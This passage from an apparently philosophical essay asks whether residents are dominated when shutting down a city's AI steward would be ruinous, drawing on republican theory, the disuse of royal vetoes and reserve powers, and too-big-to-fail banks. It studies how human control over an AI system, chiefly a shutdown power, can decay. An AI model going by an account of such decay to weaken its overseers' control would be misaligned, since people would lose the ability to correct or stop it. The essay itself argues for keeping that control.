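In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett holds that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has more power than they do and can use it arbitrarily. He defines dependence as what it would cost them to leave, including the risks, so domination increases with that cost. A slave whose master would kill him for running away faces an enormous cost, while a worker with another job waiting faces hardly any.

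On Lovett's definition of domination, a ruinous shutdown is a high cost of exit, and that cost deepens the residents' dependence each year that the fallback decays. But dependence is only one of his conditions for domination. If published rules kept the steward's power from being arbitrary, the residents could depend on it heavily without being dominated. A council that couldn't shut the steward down without ruinous harm would need a court or an official able to enforce those rules by ordering an override.

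Lovett also argues that a just society minimises avoidable domination. In the earlier discussion of costs, keeping the dispatchers and hand valves cost 8 million a year and was worth 5 million as insurance. A council that counted only services would give them up to save a net 3 million. On Lovett's view, it should also consider what residents would lose. In a city of a million people, 3 a head each year seems cheap if it keeps residents from depending on a power they cannot leave.

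Susan Moller Okin showed how the difficulty of leaving a marriage affects people who never leave. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she described a cycle that begins before marriage. Girls who expect to do most of the child-rearing choose work that fits around it, which tends to pay less. Once they marry, it makes sense for the lower earner to cut her hours. Her earning power falls while her husband's rises, so a divorce would hurt her more each year, and both of them know it. He gets his way more often about money, housework and where they live, without ever having to mention divorce. Okin drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave.

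The size of the gap is open to question. Okin cited Lenore Weitzman's finding that divorce in California cut women's standard of living by 73 per cent and raised men's by 42 per cent. Richard Peterson later reanalysed the same data and got a fall of 27 per cent and a rise of 10 per cent. Even with the smaller figures, one partner would be much more afraid of leaving than the other, which is enough for Okin's argument about bargaining.

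The wives she describes had a full legal right to divorce, just as the council has a full legal right to shut the steward down. When the vendor's contract comes up for renewal, the council and the vendor both know what refusal would mean. The council might drop its request for an independent audit before anyone has made a threat. The records would contain a series of agreed contracts and no sign that the council had given anything up.

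### Farmers, power companies and other things people need

Anyone who says that reliance is domination when it is hard to end has to explain why farmers don't dominate everyone else. People can't live without food, but a shopper can do without any particular farmer. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* attributes a similar view to Robert Taylor, who holds that people in competitive markets can easily leave exploitative relationships, so no agent can impose its will on them. Electricity is a harder case, because most households have only one set of wires. Regulation usually protects them by requiring the company to serve everyone who pays and by limiting what it can charge.

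People who badly need something come under the will of its supplier if they have only one supplier and it has wide discretion. Need alone is not enough. The city's steward fits this description because it is the only source of water and beds and decides case by case who gets them. If it had published rules, a right of appeal and a second system ready to run, it would be more like a power company.

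According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that rule by algorithm can reduce domination compared with rule by human officials, because algorithms have no will of their own, leave less to officials' discretion, and make decisions that aren't affected by hunger. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the system, or it may just pass on the will of its makers. A council loses that influence as shutting down its steward becomes harder.

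Even easy exit may not be enough to prevent domination. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave a particular firm, and even when a basic income lets them leave employment altogether. Similarly, a city might be able to change vendors overnight but have only three to choose from, all offering similar terms. The three together might then dominate the city even though no single one did.

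### What slips under the cost

A costly switch might still protect people from gross abuse, though not from small impositions. The council would stop a steward that let thousands die, but not one that gave the vendor's friends slightly better appointments. Pettit's standard of freedom leaves some room for this compromise. He doesn't ask for protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties. He asks that people be able to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Residents could pass that test if only small impositions went unchecked.

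Because the council adds up harm over the whole city, it can accept severe harm to a few people. In the earlier example, a council that looked twenty years ahead would tolerate departures of up to 13 million a year. Spread evenly over a million residents, that is 13 each, which is a nuisance. But if the whole 13 million fell on a hundred dialysis patients, each would lose 130,000 a year, and some might die. The council would leave the steward running in both cases because the total is the same.

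The compromise therefore works for the city as a whole but can fail badly for a minority. Republicans can't dismiss this, because they want security for each person equally. Pettit quotes Cicero's remark that liberty is not liberty at all unless it is equal throughout. The dialysis patients need a control that can be used on their behalf without much disruption, such as a doctor who can overrule the steward on a single bed. The switch could then be reserved for disasters that hurt nearly everyone.

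Small impositions can also add up to a good reason for deference. Simpson draws a test from Pettit's own reasoning, that a person isn't free if it is sensible for him to ingratiate himself with the powerful. A baker whose permit is reviewed each spring may decide not to complain in February about his hours. The steward's record of never punishing complaints matters little if the baker can't know that it won't punish his and the council would never shut it down over one bakery. He would have less need to keep quiet if he could appeal to an official who could restore his permit by the end of the week.

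### Who made shutdown expensive

A shutdown can become ruinous for several reasons. The city might be in a desert where human staff could never have balanced the water supply. Past councils might have laid off the dispatchers to save money. The vendor might have stored the records in a format only its own system can read. Universities might have stopped teaching grid operation because every other city had a steward.

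Lovett's measure gives the same result in these cases, since leaving is equally hard whoever made it so. Lovett and Pettit discuss a similar case in nineteenth-century marriage, where employers who would not hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. They conclude that many people share responsibility for such domination, perhaps very unequally. In his newer paper, Pettit adds that people can have a complaint even when there is no culprit. If a new technology makes their hard-won skills worthless without anyone meaning them harm, they can still complain to a state that could put things right and doesn't. In the city, then, the residents are equally exposed whatever the history, which mostly determines who should pay to rebuild the fallback.

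Pettit counts attaching a cost to an option as interference. A vendor that deliberately makes leaving expensive by locking up the city's records therefore interferes with the council's choice about whether to leave. That is wrong in itself, even if the steward's allocations are impeccable.

The desert city raises the opposite possibility, that a steward does not dominate people when the harm from shutting it down is unavoidable. In a note to *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit argues that a state does not impose its will on its members merely by continuing to exist, because there is no acceptable alternative to its doing so. A vendor might say the same of an indispensable steward, but this would excuse only keeping the steward running. The steward would still choose who gets the next bed, just as a state that can't reasonably dissolve itself still chooses which laws to pass. The excuse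 is even weaker where people once had an acceptable alternative and somebody dismantled it.

Past consent doesn't change much either. Even if the residents voted for the steward by a large majority thirty years ago, many of those voters have since died or moved away, and the people who replaced them would lose too much by voting against it.

### Losing a benefit and suffering a penalty

When the council shuts down the steward, the city loses the steward's services, but nobody is punishing the city. Hamilton quotes an early definition by Pettit, on which interference is "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". A steward that has been switched off isn't attempting anything, so it isn't interfering in this sense. The city is therefore in a better position than one whose steward threatens to wreck the pumps if anyone tries to shut it down.

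Whether the city loses only a benefit depends on the baseline, and one possible baseline is its position before it had a steward. In the earlier example, the steward was worth 100 a year, and the dispatchers could deliver 90 before the city let their skills decay to 40. If the council shuts the steward down while the dispatchers are still good, the city falls from 100 to 90 and loses only what the steward had added. If it waits until their skills have decayed, the city falls to 40, which is 50 below the baseline. Nobody intended that loss, but it will discourage the council as much as a fine would.

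The other comparison is with what people have a right to. As Pettit reports, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks interference means invading someone's body or property, or leaving their choices worse than they are entitled to. If residents are entitled to drinking water, withdrawing it is interference by this standard, whatever the supply was like before the steward. A resident probably isn't entitled to the extra few minutes of sleep that the steward's bus timetable gives her.

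Someone can also turn a lost benefit into a penalty by choosing when the loss happens. If the vendor tells the council to accept higher fees or lose the steward on Friday, it is using the city's need for the steward to pressure the council. The city would lose the same benefits if the council chose to shut the steward down, but here the vendor controls the loss. A contract that required the vendor to keep the steward running for two years after a dispute would remove this threat, but it would not reduce what the city loses when the council itself orders a shutdown.

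### Should freedom depend on what others could do?

Everything so far assumes that a power to interfere can make people unfree even if nobody uses it. Simpson thinks this leads to absurdity. He imagines a slave with three kindly masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. The slave is safe only as long as they go on wishing him well, so on republican principles they dominate him. The same is true of anyone with neighbours, so Simpson thinks nobody in society can have republican freedom. He concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue, and that people with strong enough inner restraint don't threaten anyone's freedom.

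Kolodny makes a related objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks republicans worry about what happens in an imaginary world when they should worry about whether one person actually ranks as another's inferior. He calls this subordination and allows that some of it is harmless, such as a pupil's subordination to a teacher, an example Icardi reports in *Relations of Inferiority*. For Kolodny, unequal power is objectionable when it lacks "tempering" factors, such as limits on its reach or an easy way out of the relationship.

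Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson with the example of a woman who jogs through a park. Any two people who live nearby could attack her together. But to have the power to do it, they must be able to learn that they share the wish and agree on a plan, and strangers normally can't. Lovett and Pettit contrast her with a Black customer who walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders him out, the others will help, so they dominate him even if they let him finish his coffee. The reply seems right about strangers in a park. It is less convincing about the three masters, who could easily find out that they share a wish and agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave might have reason to fear the masters even before they formed one.

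Simpson's view would make the city's switch less important. A steward with reliable inner restraint, which might include corrigibility, would leave the residents free even if turning it off would do them too much harm. But they would be relying on their judgement of the steward's inner workings. They would still have a reason to keep shutdown practical in case that judgement was wrong, even though their freedom would not depend on it.

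On Kolodny's view, software can't subordinate anybody, because only people can rank above other people. The residents' complaint would have to be against the officials or engineers whose decisions the steward carries out. Icardi objects that this misses some imbalances of power that are hard to trace to particular people, and the power of a steward trained by thousands of engineers might be one of them. Kolodny takes up this criticism in *Replies*. But where there is someone to complain about, an easy way out helps make unequal power tolerable, and residents don't have one if a shutdown would be ruinous. Kolodny therefore has a reason to care how much harm a shutdown would do, even though he rejects the republican definition of freedom.

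### The people who hold the switch

Making shutdown less disruptive is also dangerous, because it gives more power to whoever can order it. A councillor who could take one district off the steward's water system without affecting anyone else could use that threat to make the district's residents defer to her. The council deploys the steward, so Maas's complaint about deployers applies to the council too.

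Kolodny argues that any body able to restrain a powerful state could harm people just by ceasing to restrain it. Pettit calls this a bad argument when it concerns the people as a whole, because they can act together only through plans that the constitution provides, and it provides none for withdrawing protection from a chosen victim. Similarly, following the rules of the road lets drivers avoid collisions without giving them the power to attack cyclists together.

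That defence doesn't extend to the council. Pettit uses a local council as his example of a body that can make new plans as it goes along, and he says it would dominate the residents of an area if it had the power to discriminate against them. A council that dislikes the east side can let the steward's bias against residents there continue, and claim that a shutdown would be too costly. Voters will find that excuse easiest to believe when a shutdown really would be ruinous, so a costly switch can protect the council from being held to account, as well as protecting the steward from being shut down.

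The city can reduce this danger by letting the council take back hospital beds or water only as a whole service, so that the burden falls on councillors' own families as well as on their opponents. If the council could take back one street at a time, it could single out opponents, which is much closer to a master's power to punish. The city could also require a public reason for any shutdown and let residents ask a court to order one that the council refuses. But a court order would cause the same sudden loss of water and hospital care, so the court would also need a fallback before it could give the order.

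## What long disuse did to royal vetoes and reserve powers

A power can also disappear because nobody uses it. If a city went thirty years without shutting down its steward, the vendor's lawyers might argue that the council's power to do so had lapsed, even if the city could manage without the steward. No AI steward has existed long enough to test that argument, but many constitutions contain emergency powers that went unused for much longer. Some worked when their holders tried them. Others had become unusable, and a few holders lost their power because they tried to use it.

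The best-documented example is the British royal veto. A bill passed by Parliament becomes law only when the monarch gives it royal assent, so the monarch could block any bill by refusing. The veto is a reserve power, a legal power that a head of state or higher authority is expected to use only in exceptional cases.

### How British monarchs stopped using the veto

Monarchs once used the veto freely. In a speech reprinted in *Proceedings in Parliament (1909-32)*, the prime minister H. H. Asquith recalled that Elizabeth I had refused 48 of 91 bills at the end of a single session. William III refused five public bills between 1692 and 1696. One would have stopped him dismissing judges at will, and another would have limited each parliament to three years. He accepted a similar limit a year later.

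Queen Anne was the last monarch to use the veto, on 11 March 1708. Parliament had passed a bill to arm a militia in Scotland, which had united with England the year before. On the day she was due to approve it, news came that a French fleet was sailing for Scotland. Her ministers feared the militia would be disloyal, and she refused assent on their advice. Evans (2020), in *Braking the law*, doubts that she was defying Parliament.

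No monarch has vetoed a bill of the British Parliament since. This is partly because ministers came to need a majority in the House of Commons to stay in office, and a government with a majority can defeat a bill long before it reaches the monarch. Ministers can also block a bill that would lead to new public spending by refusing to propose the financial resolution it needs. Evans describes a recent bill on the number of MPs that passed its second reading by 229 votes to 44 and then stalled because ministers would not propose the resolution.

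British governments block bills fairly often, by means that cause much less trouble than a royal refusal would. Similarly, a council that overrides its steward's decisions every week might go decades without a shutdown and still be firmly in control.

### George V and Irish Home Rule

In 1909 Asquith gave the royal veto as an example of a legal power that had become "dormant, moribund, and for all practical purposes dead". He said he could lawfully advise the King the next day to refuse a bill, but that a minister who did so would deserve impeachment.

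Within four years, some people wanted the royal veto back. The Parliament Act 1911 had ended the House of Lords' power to block most bills permanently, and Asquith's government was using the Act to pass Home Rule, which would give Ireland its own parliament. Protestants in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, were drilling volunteers to resist it by force. In a letter to The Spectator (1913), a reader argued that the Crown's veto must revive now that the Lords had lost theirs, because nothing else could stop a majority party from taking the vote away from its opponents.

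George V received a great deal of advice, which *Life of Lord Oxford and Asquith* (Spender and Cyril Asquith, 1932) describes in detail. Lord Lansdowne, who led the Conservatives in the Lords, thought the King could force an election or a referendum. Andrew Bonar Law, the party's leader in the Commons, thought the King could dismiss his ministers and appoint others who would advise him differently. Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister, thought refusing assent would be a *coup d'état*.

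In a memorandum of September 1913, Asquith argued that the King could pass on information, raise objections and suggest another policy, but in the end had to accept his ministers' advice. If he intervened once, people would expect him to intervene again, perhaps for the other side. Every controversial Act would then seem to carry his personal approval, and the Crown would become "the football of contending factions".

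If Asquith was right, long disuse had made the veto harder to use. When William III refused his fifth bill, nobody could have read much into his approval of the others. But a king who refused a bill after two centuries without a veto would change what his assent meant from then on. A council that has never challenged its steward could face a similar difficulty, because after its first shutdown residents would ask why it had tolerated everything else.

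Asquith also mentioned the last time a monarch had dismissed a government that still had the support of the Commons. William IV removed Lord Melbourne in 1834 and appointed Sir Robert Peel, but he could not keep Peel in office. Peel failed to win a majority at the election that followed, and Melbourne returned within months and governed for six years.

Accounts of George V's reaction differ. Spender and Cyril Asquith write that he stayed cool and wise throughout, but the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre lists a letter in which H. H. Asquith warned Winston Churchill about the King's obsessive and volatile state. The King took legal advice on refusing assent and decided against it unless he had convincing evidence that a refusal would avert a national disaster. War broke out in August 1914. On 15 September, Asquith introduced a bill to suspend Home Rule (Hansard, 1914), and three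 days later the King assented to both the Home Rule bill and its suspension. After 206 years of disuse, the holder of the veto still thought he might use it, but whether it would have worked was never tested.

### The argument of 2019

The question of refusing royal assent returned in 2019, when Parliament passed two bills to delay Britain's departure from the European Union against the wishes of a government without a dependable majority. Some lawyers suggested that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent.

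Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, argued that the Queen should probably follow ministers' advice to refuse assent to a bill. Monarchs act on the advice of ministers who have the confidence of the Commons, and the government had just survived a confidence vote by 325 to 306. Mark Elliott disagreed in *Can the Government veto legislation* (Public Law for Everyone, 2019). He argued that monarchs need ministers' advice only when it is uncertain what they should do, and that assent involves no such uncertainty because a separate rule requires the monarch to approve any bill that Parliament has properly passed. He concluded that the Queen would have to disregard advice to refuse.

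Finnis (2019), in *Royal Assent*, proposed sparing the Queen the choice of whether to refuse a bill by having a minister, the Lord Chancellor, delay presenting it to her, perhaps until the parliamentary session ended and the bill died. In a comment below the article, David Howarth replied that Finnis had confused the Lord Chancellor with the Clerk of the Crown, an official, and that the Chancellor had no discretion to wait. Finnis answered that Howarth was confusing the procedure with the responsibility for it. After three centuries without a refusal, two experts arguing over the same page of Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary procedure, could not agree on who would be able to hold a bill back. Evans concludes that the procedure no longer has any point at which someone could veto a bill.

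Advising the monarch to refuse assent would have been politically dangerous. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2019) called it "madness" for a government to do so, because this would cast doubt on the government's ability to continue and force the head of state to reject either Parliament or the ministers. A letter to *The Times*, reprinted in Public Law for Everyone's *Royal Assent* (2019), called any such advice unconstitutional. But Stephen Laws and Richard Ekins argued in Policy Exchange's *Endangering Constitutional Government* (2019) that ministers should block bills that usurped the government's functions, first through the Commons' own rules and then, if necessary, by ending the session early.

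The Queen gave her assent to both bills. Evans takes the episode as confirmation that the veto is a dead letter. Perhaps the power survives in law but nobody would dare to use it, which has much the same effect in practice. If a council ordered an AI steward shut down at midnight, the engineers, the hospitals and the vendor would have to decide within hours whether the order was valid. Serious doubt might stop them from obeying, even if a court later upheld the order.

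### How non-use hardens into a rule

A constitutional convention is a rule of political practice that people treat as binding though courts do not enforce it. The usual test for one, which the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave in the 1930s, is whether there are precedents, whether the people involved believed a rule bound them, and whether there is a good reason for the rule.

The rule against royal vetoes easily meets Jennings's test. Every royal assent since 1708 is a precedent, and Asquith's remark about impeachment shows that ministers thought a rule bound them. The reason for the rule is that elected representatives should make the law. Anne Twomey, an Australian constitutional lawyer, applies the same test to newer disputes. In *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis* (2020), she looks at the beliefs of the people who have to follow the rule. In the 2019 dispute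 over parliamentary procedure, those people included the Speaker and a majority of MPs.

The test shows why long disuse alone doesn't make a power obsolete. Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, argued during the Home Rule crisis that a power meant for rare use can't become obsolete merely because it is rarely used. Twomey's *The Veiled Sceptre* (2018) takes a similar view of reserve powers. Craig quotes its comparison of them to a fire extinguisher, which may hang on the wall for years before anyone needs it. Years without a fire don't show that the household has given up its right to use the extinguisher, but the extinguisher may fail if nobody inspects it.

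The significance of long disuse depends on how often there was an occasion to use the power. Suppose, as an invented example, that a council that felt free to act would order a shutdown on one in five of the occasions that seemed to call for it. If there were ten such occasions in thirty years, the chance that it would never act is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. A council that felt bound not to act would never order a shutdown. Thirty years without one would therefore be about nine times as likely if the council felt bound than if it felt free. If there were no such occasions, the same thirty years would not be evidence either way.

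Balfour used a related argument against Asquith in 1909, after the Lords had rejected the government's budget. Asquith said that this ended an unbroken tradition. Balfour replied that the tradition was much shorter than it looked, because governments had begun putting all the year's taxes into a single bill only within living memory, and earlier Lords had had no such bill to reject.

The council can influence what its inaction means. If the minutes record that it considered a shutdown and found no need for one, they are evidence that it thought the decision was its own. If they record that councillors thought it wasn't their place to interfere, they are evidence of the belief that Jennings's test requires. The test's remaining requirement is a good reason for the rule. Elected government can't be the reason here, because the council is elected and the steward isn't, but expertise might be.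 Since 1998 the British Treasury has had a legal power to give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy in extreme circumstances. No government has used it, and many people would think that politicians should leave interest rates to the experts. Residents could easily come to think that the council should leave water to the steward for the same reason.

### What other people build on non-use

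When people don't expect a power to be used, they make plans that can make it harder to use. *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left* (Hazell and Morris, 2019) describes how this happened with the monarch's power to choose a prime minister. Until the 1960s, if a Conservative prime minister resigned between elections, the monarch consulted senior party figures and chose a successor. In 1965 the party began to elect its leader. Nobody repealed the monarch's power, but the party now chose the successor before the monarch had to act. Under official guidance published around the 2010 election, the parties were also expected to settle among themselves who could govern, so that the monarch would not have to choose.

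Parliament removed other powers by statute, as when the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 ended the monarch's power to dissolve it. Hazell and Morris treated that power as gone, but Parliament repealed the Act in 2022 and restored the power. A legislature can therefore bring back a lapsed control if it wants to. Restoring this one was easy because the old procedure had been out of use for only eleven years and many of the people who had worked with it were still around.

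Canada's power of disallowance declined more slowly. Under the 1867 constitution, the federal cabinet may cancel any provincial law within a year of receiving it. Federal governments used this power 112 times. In the early decades they often used it to protect their own powers or the rights of property owners. In 1937 the federal cabinet cancelled laws that Alberta's new government had passed to control the banks. Alberta argued that the power no longer existed, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld it in 1938 because the question was one of law, not constitutional usage.

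The federal government last used disallowance in 1943, against an Alberta law that barred land sales to enemy aliens and to Hutterites, a pacifist religious community. A court victory had preserved the power in law but had not made it popular. The provinces had grown in standing, and a court challenge to a provincial law caused less political trouble than cancellation by Ottawa. After 1982, challengers could also rely on a constitutional charter of rights. Prime ministers who disliked a provincial law left it to the judges.

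An official who revived a related power got no support. In 1961 Frank Bastedo, the Crown's representative in Saskatchewan, held back a provincial bill and referred it to the federal cabinet. He had not consulted the federal government first. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker had not wanted the bill held back, and his government promptly approved it. Bastedo had the legal authority to stop the bill, but the people whose help he needed no longer expected anyone to use that authority.

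### When courts treat practice as law

In 1938 the Canadian court protected the power of disallowance, which was falling out of favour. By 1981 the same court described that power as still open in law but, for practical purposes, in disuse. In the 1981 case, which was about how to amend the constitution, the judges used Jennings's test to identify a convention but declined to enforce it. Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions in Court*, calls this the modern Commonwealth view, under which courts may recognise conventions but not enforce them. On this view, a council would keep its legal power to shut down the steward after any period of disuse, although a judge might note that everyone had expected the council not to use it.

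American courts can go further. *Constitution by Convention* argues that long-settled practice helps to determine what the law is, sometimes decisively. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in a 2014 case about the president's power to appoint officials while the Senate is in recess. The Constitution does not say how long a recess must last. Because presidents had almost never made appointments during very short breaks, the court ruled that a break of less than ten days is normally too short.

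A by-law that says only that the council "may shut down the steward" similarly lets practice determine the limits of that power. If councils have only stopped the steward for maintenance, with the vendor's agreement, a court might conclude that the power covers nothing more. The by-law could prevent this by stating that the power does not lapse through disuse and does not need anyone's consent.

### The holder's advisers

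Nobody has a reason to keep expert staff for a power that is never used. George V had many advisers in 1913, but nearly all were party politicians, and his official advisers were the ministers whose bill he was thinking of refusing. Spender and Cyril Asquith remark that these politicians' views of what the Crown could do generally matched what they wanted it to do.

Evans considers whether Britain should create a new royal veto to protect the constitution and concludes that the monarch would need advice from outside party politics. He suggests the Supreme Court or a new, highly trusted council. Ministers couldn't give it because they draw their authority from the Parliament whose law the monarch would be judging. The city's council would have the same problem if the only people who understood the steward worked for its vendor.

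Sir John Kerr, who became governor-general of Australia in 1974, took more trouble to prepare. The governor-general represents the monarch and holds the Crown's reserve powers in Australia, and Kerr needed to understand the constitution sooner than most people expected. According to a review of Twomey's *The Veiled Sceptre* in *Australian Book Review*, he convened an academic seminar to educate himself about it.

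### Two powers that worked after long disuse

In October 1975 the opposition in the Australian Senate held up the bills that funded the government and demanded an election. The prime minister, Gough Whitlam, refused to call one. He had a majority in the lower house and assumed that the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, would act only on the prime minister's advice. Officials expected the money to run out within weeks.

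On 11 November 1975 the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam. No governor-general had dismissed a federal government since federation in 1901, although the governor of New South Wales had dismissed that state's premier in 1932. Kerr appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, on condition that he secure the funding the Senate had been blocking and call an election. The Senate passed the funding bills that afternoon. The lower house voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved Parliament before the house could do anything more. Fraser won the December election by a wide margin.

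Several things made the power usable. The written constitution said that ministers held office at the governor-general's pleasure. Kerr had obtained written advice from the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, against Whitlam's instructions. A week before the dismissal, the Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, had written to Kerr that he did not believe long disuse ended such powers. Above all, Fraser was ready to take over the same day. William IV had also found a willing replacement in Peel, but the voters did not back him.

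The dismissal also depended on surprise. Whitlam could have asked the Queen to remove Kerr, and Kerr later said he gave no warning because he feared this. Many Australians never forgave Kerr. He left office early, in 1977, and no governor-general has dismissed a federal government since. The power worked and remains in the constitution, but his treatment may make his successors more reluctant to use it.

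The second, much calmer case involves section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998, which lets a British minister stop a bill of the Scottish Parliament from going for royal assent if it would harm the operation of the law in areas reserved to the British Parliament. No minister used it for more than twenty years after the Scottish Parliament opened in 1999. In January 2023 the Scottish secretary, Alister Jack, used it to block a bill that would have made it easier for people to change their legal gender. The Scottish government challenged him in court, lost that December and decided not to appeal. The bill did not become law.

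Section 35 had gone unused, but officials kept it in mind. After a bill passes, the minister has only four weeks to use the power, and law officers have the same four weeks to refer the bill to the Supreme Court. Government lawyers therefore have a reason to check every bill, and letting the deadline pass is a kind of decision by the minister. The Act also names who holds the power, sets out the grounds for using it and requires written reasons, which gave the court something definite to review. A city could copy this by requiring the council to vote every year on whether to keep the steward running. The vote would keep people aware that the decision belongs to the council, though it would not test whether the shutdown switch works.

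### Losing a power by using it

The Lords' rejection of the 1909 budget was the kind of revival that Balfour had defended. He told the Commons that the Lords had rarely exercised this power but had never abandoned it. The rejection was legal, as even Asquith accepted. After two general elections, Parliament passed the 1911 Act, which removed the Lords' power to block budgets and allowed them only to delay most other bills.

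Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg lost the power to block laws after only saying that he would use it. The constitution required him to approve laws as well as publish them. In December 2008 he told political leaders that his conscience would not let him approve a bill to legalise euthanasia. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed the bill but thought the Grand Duke should not obstruct parliament. Within days, the deputies began amending the constitution to remove the requirement for his approval, and finished in March 2009. Henri stayed on the throne and signed the euthanasia law, since his signature now meant only that he was publishing it.

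In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law that allowed abortion. With his agreement, ministers declared him unable to reign, signed the law themselves, and had parliament restore him shortly afterwards. Baudouin kept his formal power to refuse, but ministers now had a way to get round it.

A holder who tries to revive a disused power gives opponents a reason and an opportunity to abolish it. The risk to the holder depends on who can change the rules. The Luxembourg parliament could rewrite the constitution within months. The Scottish Parliament couldn't repeal section 35, and Whitlam had no time to change the rules. If a city council tried to shut down its AI steward after decades without using that power, a national government that disliked the disruption might take the power away.

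### A veto that most people were glad to lose

These histories show how powers lapse, but the royal veto is a poor guide to whether a lapse is harmful. When the veto lapsed, a hereditary monarch lost the power to overrule elected representatives. In republican terms, one possible master lost a means of interfering, and the people gained control over the government. If the council could no longer shut down the steward, control would instead move away from the people's representatives.

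The causes differ too. Britain could manage without any particular set of ministers, and voters often replaced them, so dependence on ministers does not explain why the veto fell out of use. The Crown's dependence on Parliament did play some part, because after 1689 monarchs needed regular grants of money from Parliament to pay for wars and government, which made it unwise to provoke the Commons. The public had little to fear from losing the veto, since other people could do everything useful that the veto did.

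Another difference is that the convention against royal vetoes is strong partly because most people think it is right. The same three centuries of disuse would have mattered less if the monarch had been the only protection against an unelected ruler. According to Law Society Journal, Twomey's book treats constitutional crises as conflicts between principles, including representative government and the duty to act on the advice of responsible ministers. In the city, the principle of representative government would support the council's power, no matter how long it had gone unused.

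### Kings who lost power to their stewards

A much older case is a closer parallel because power moved from the ruler to the steward. The Merovingians ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Each king had a mayor of the palace, an office that began as chief steward of the royal household. The mayors came to control royal lands and appointments, and later commanded armies. Nobles who wanted land or office increasingly had to deal with the mayor.

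The king's title kept its force for a long time after that. In the 650s a mayor called Grimoald put his own son on the throne, and rival nobles had Grimoald killed. By 737 the title had weakened so much that when King Theuderic IV died, the mayor Charles Martel ruled without a king until his own death in 741. His sons put a new king, Childeric III, on the throne in 743, probably because they faced rebellions and wanted a legitimate monarch to justify their rule.

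In 751 Charles's son Pippin took the throne himself. According to the Frankish royal annals, he first asked Pope Zachary whether it was good for kings to have no power. Zachary answered that it would be better to give the title of king to the man who held the power. Pippin had Childeric's long hair, the mark of his dynasty, cut off and sent him to a monastery.

Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, later wrote that the last Merovingians had nothing left but the royal title. They sat on the throne, received ambassadors and gave the answers they had been told to give, much as a council might read out its steward's recommendations. But Einhard was writing for the family that had displaced them, which benefited if the old kings seemed useless. Surviving legal records show King Childebert III, who died in 711, ruling against his own mayor's family, so the kings may have lost their power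 later and more suddenly than Einhard suggests.

The mayors also differed from a corrigible steward in that they wanted power for their families and fought wars to get it. Pippin's rise was therefore partly a seizure of power and partly a result of the king's neglect. The Merovingian case supports a narrower point, that someone who runs the administration for a ruler can become the person everyone else relies on while the ruler's formal position stays the same. In the city, the vendor is more likely than the steward to become that person.

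### The warnings that nobody records

Historians remember the dismissal of a prime minister much better than a private warning that made dismissal unnecessary. Twomey notes that Malcolm Turnbull, a later Australian prime minister, revealed such a warning in his memoirs. While his government was temporarily in a minority, the governor-general told him not to expect agreement if he asked to suspend Parliament. Twomey adds that these warnings rarely become public, and that British ministers may have received some in 2019.

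The royal veto was less dormant than its British record suggests. Long after 1708, monarchs still refused bills from British colonies on the advice of British ministers. Twomey reports that in 1979 the British Foreign Secretary told the governor of New South Wales that the Queen would refuse a bill to end appeals from the state to a court in London. Craig adds that the state let the bill lapse, which avoided a formal refusal. The threat of a veto decided the result, but a list of vetoes would not include this case.

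An unused power can influence people even when they believe they could defeat it. British ministers must seek the consent of the Prince of Wales before Parliament passes a bill that affects his estates. In the early 1990s, Prince Charles objected to a plan that would have let some of his tenants buy their homes. Officials thought that ministers could prevail, but they wanted to avoid a constitutional dispute, and the government reluctantly exempted his tenants. He never refused consent. Many people would object to this influence, and the public learned about it only decades later.

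Long disuse of a power is weaker evidence that its holder felt bound not to use it if the holder was privately threatening to do so. In the earlier invented example, ten occasions without a shutdown favoured the view that the council felt bound by about nine to one. If the council privately threatened a shutdown on four of those occasions and the vendor gave way, then it held back on only six. The odds fall to about four to one, and the four threats are also evidence that the power still worked.

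The record also leaves out many failures. Kerr acted partly because he had good reason to think he would succeed. An official who doubts that an old power still works will usually not try to use it, so historians have no failed attempt to write about. The known attempts may therefore make disused powers look more reliable than they are, while the missing warnings make them look less reliable. A handful of cases from different countries can't show which effect is larger, so they give no sound basis for estimating how long a shutdown power could go unused before it stopped working.

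## Banks that governments could not afford to close

Some powers fail even though their holders use them often. American regulators closed 465 banks between 2008 and 2012, typically on a Friday evening so that another bank could reopen the branches on Monday. They had clear legal authority and experienced staff. But when the largest financial firms got into trouble in the same years, governments usually rescued them because so many other people and businesses depended on them. Such firms are called "too big to fail", a phrase that caught on in 1984 after regulators rescued Continental Illinois, one of the largest banks in the United States.

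### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In September 2008 Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with $639 billion of assets, was running out of cash. Six months earlier the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy a smaller investment bank, Bear Stearns, and many investors expected something similar for Lehman. Officials spent a weekend looking for a buyer. The British bank Barclays was interested, but British rules required its shareholders to vote before it could guarantee Lehman's debts, and the British regulator would not waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September.

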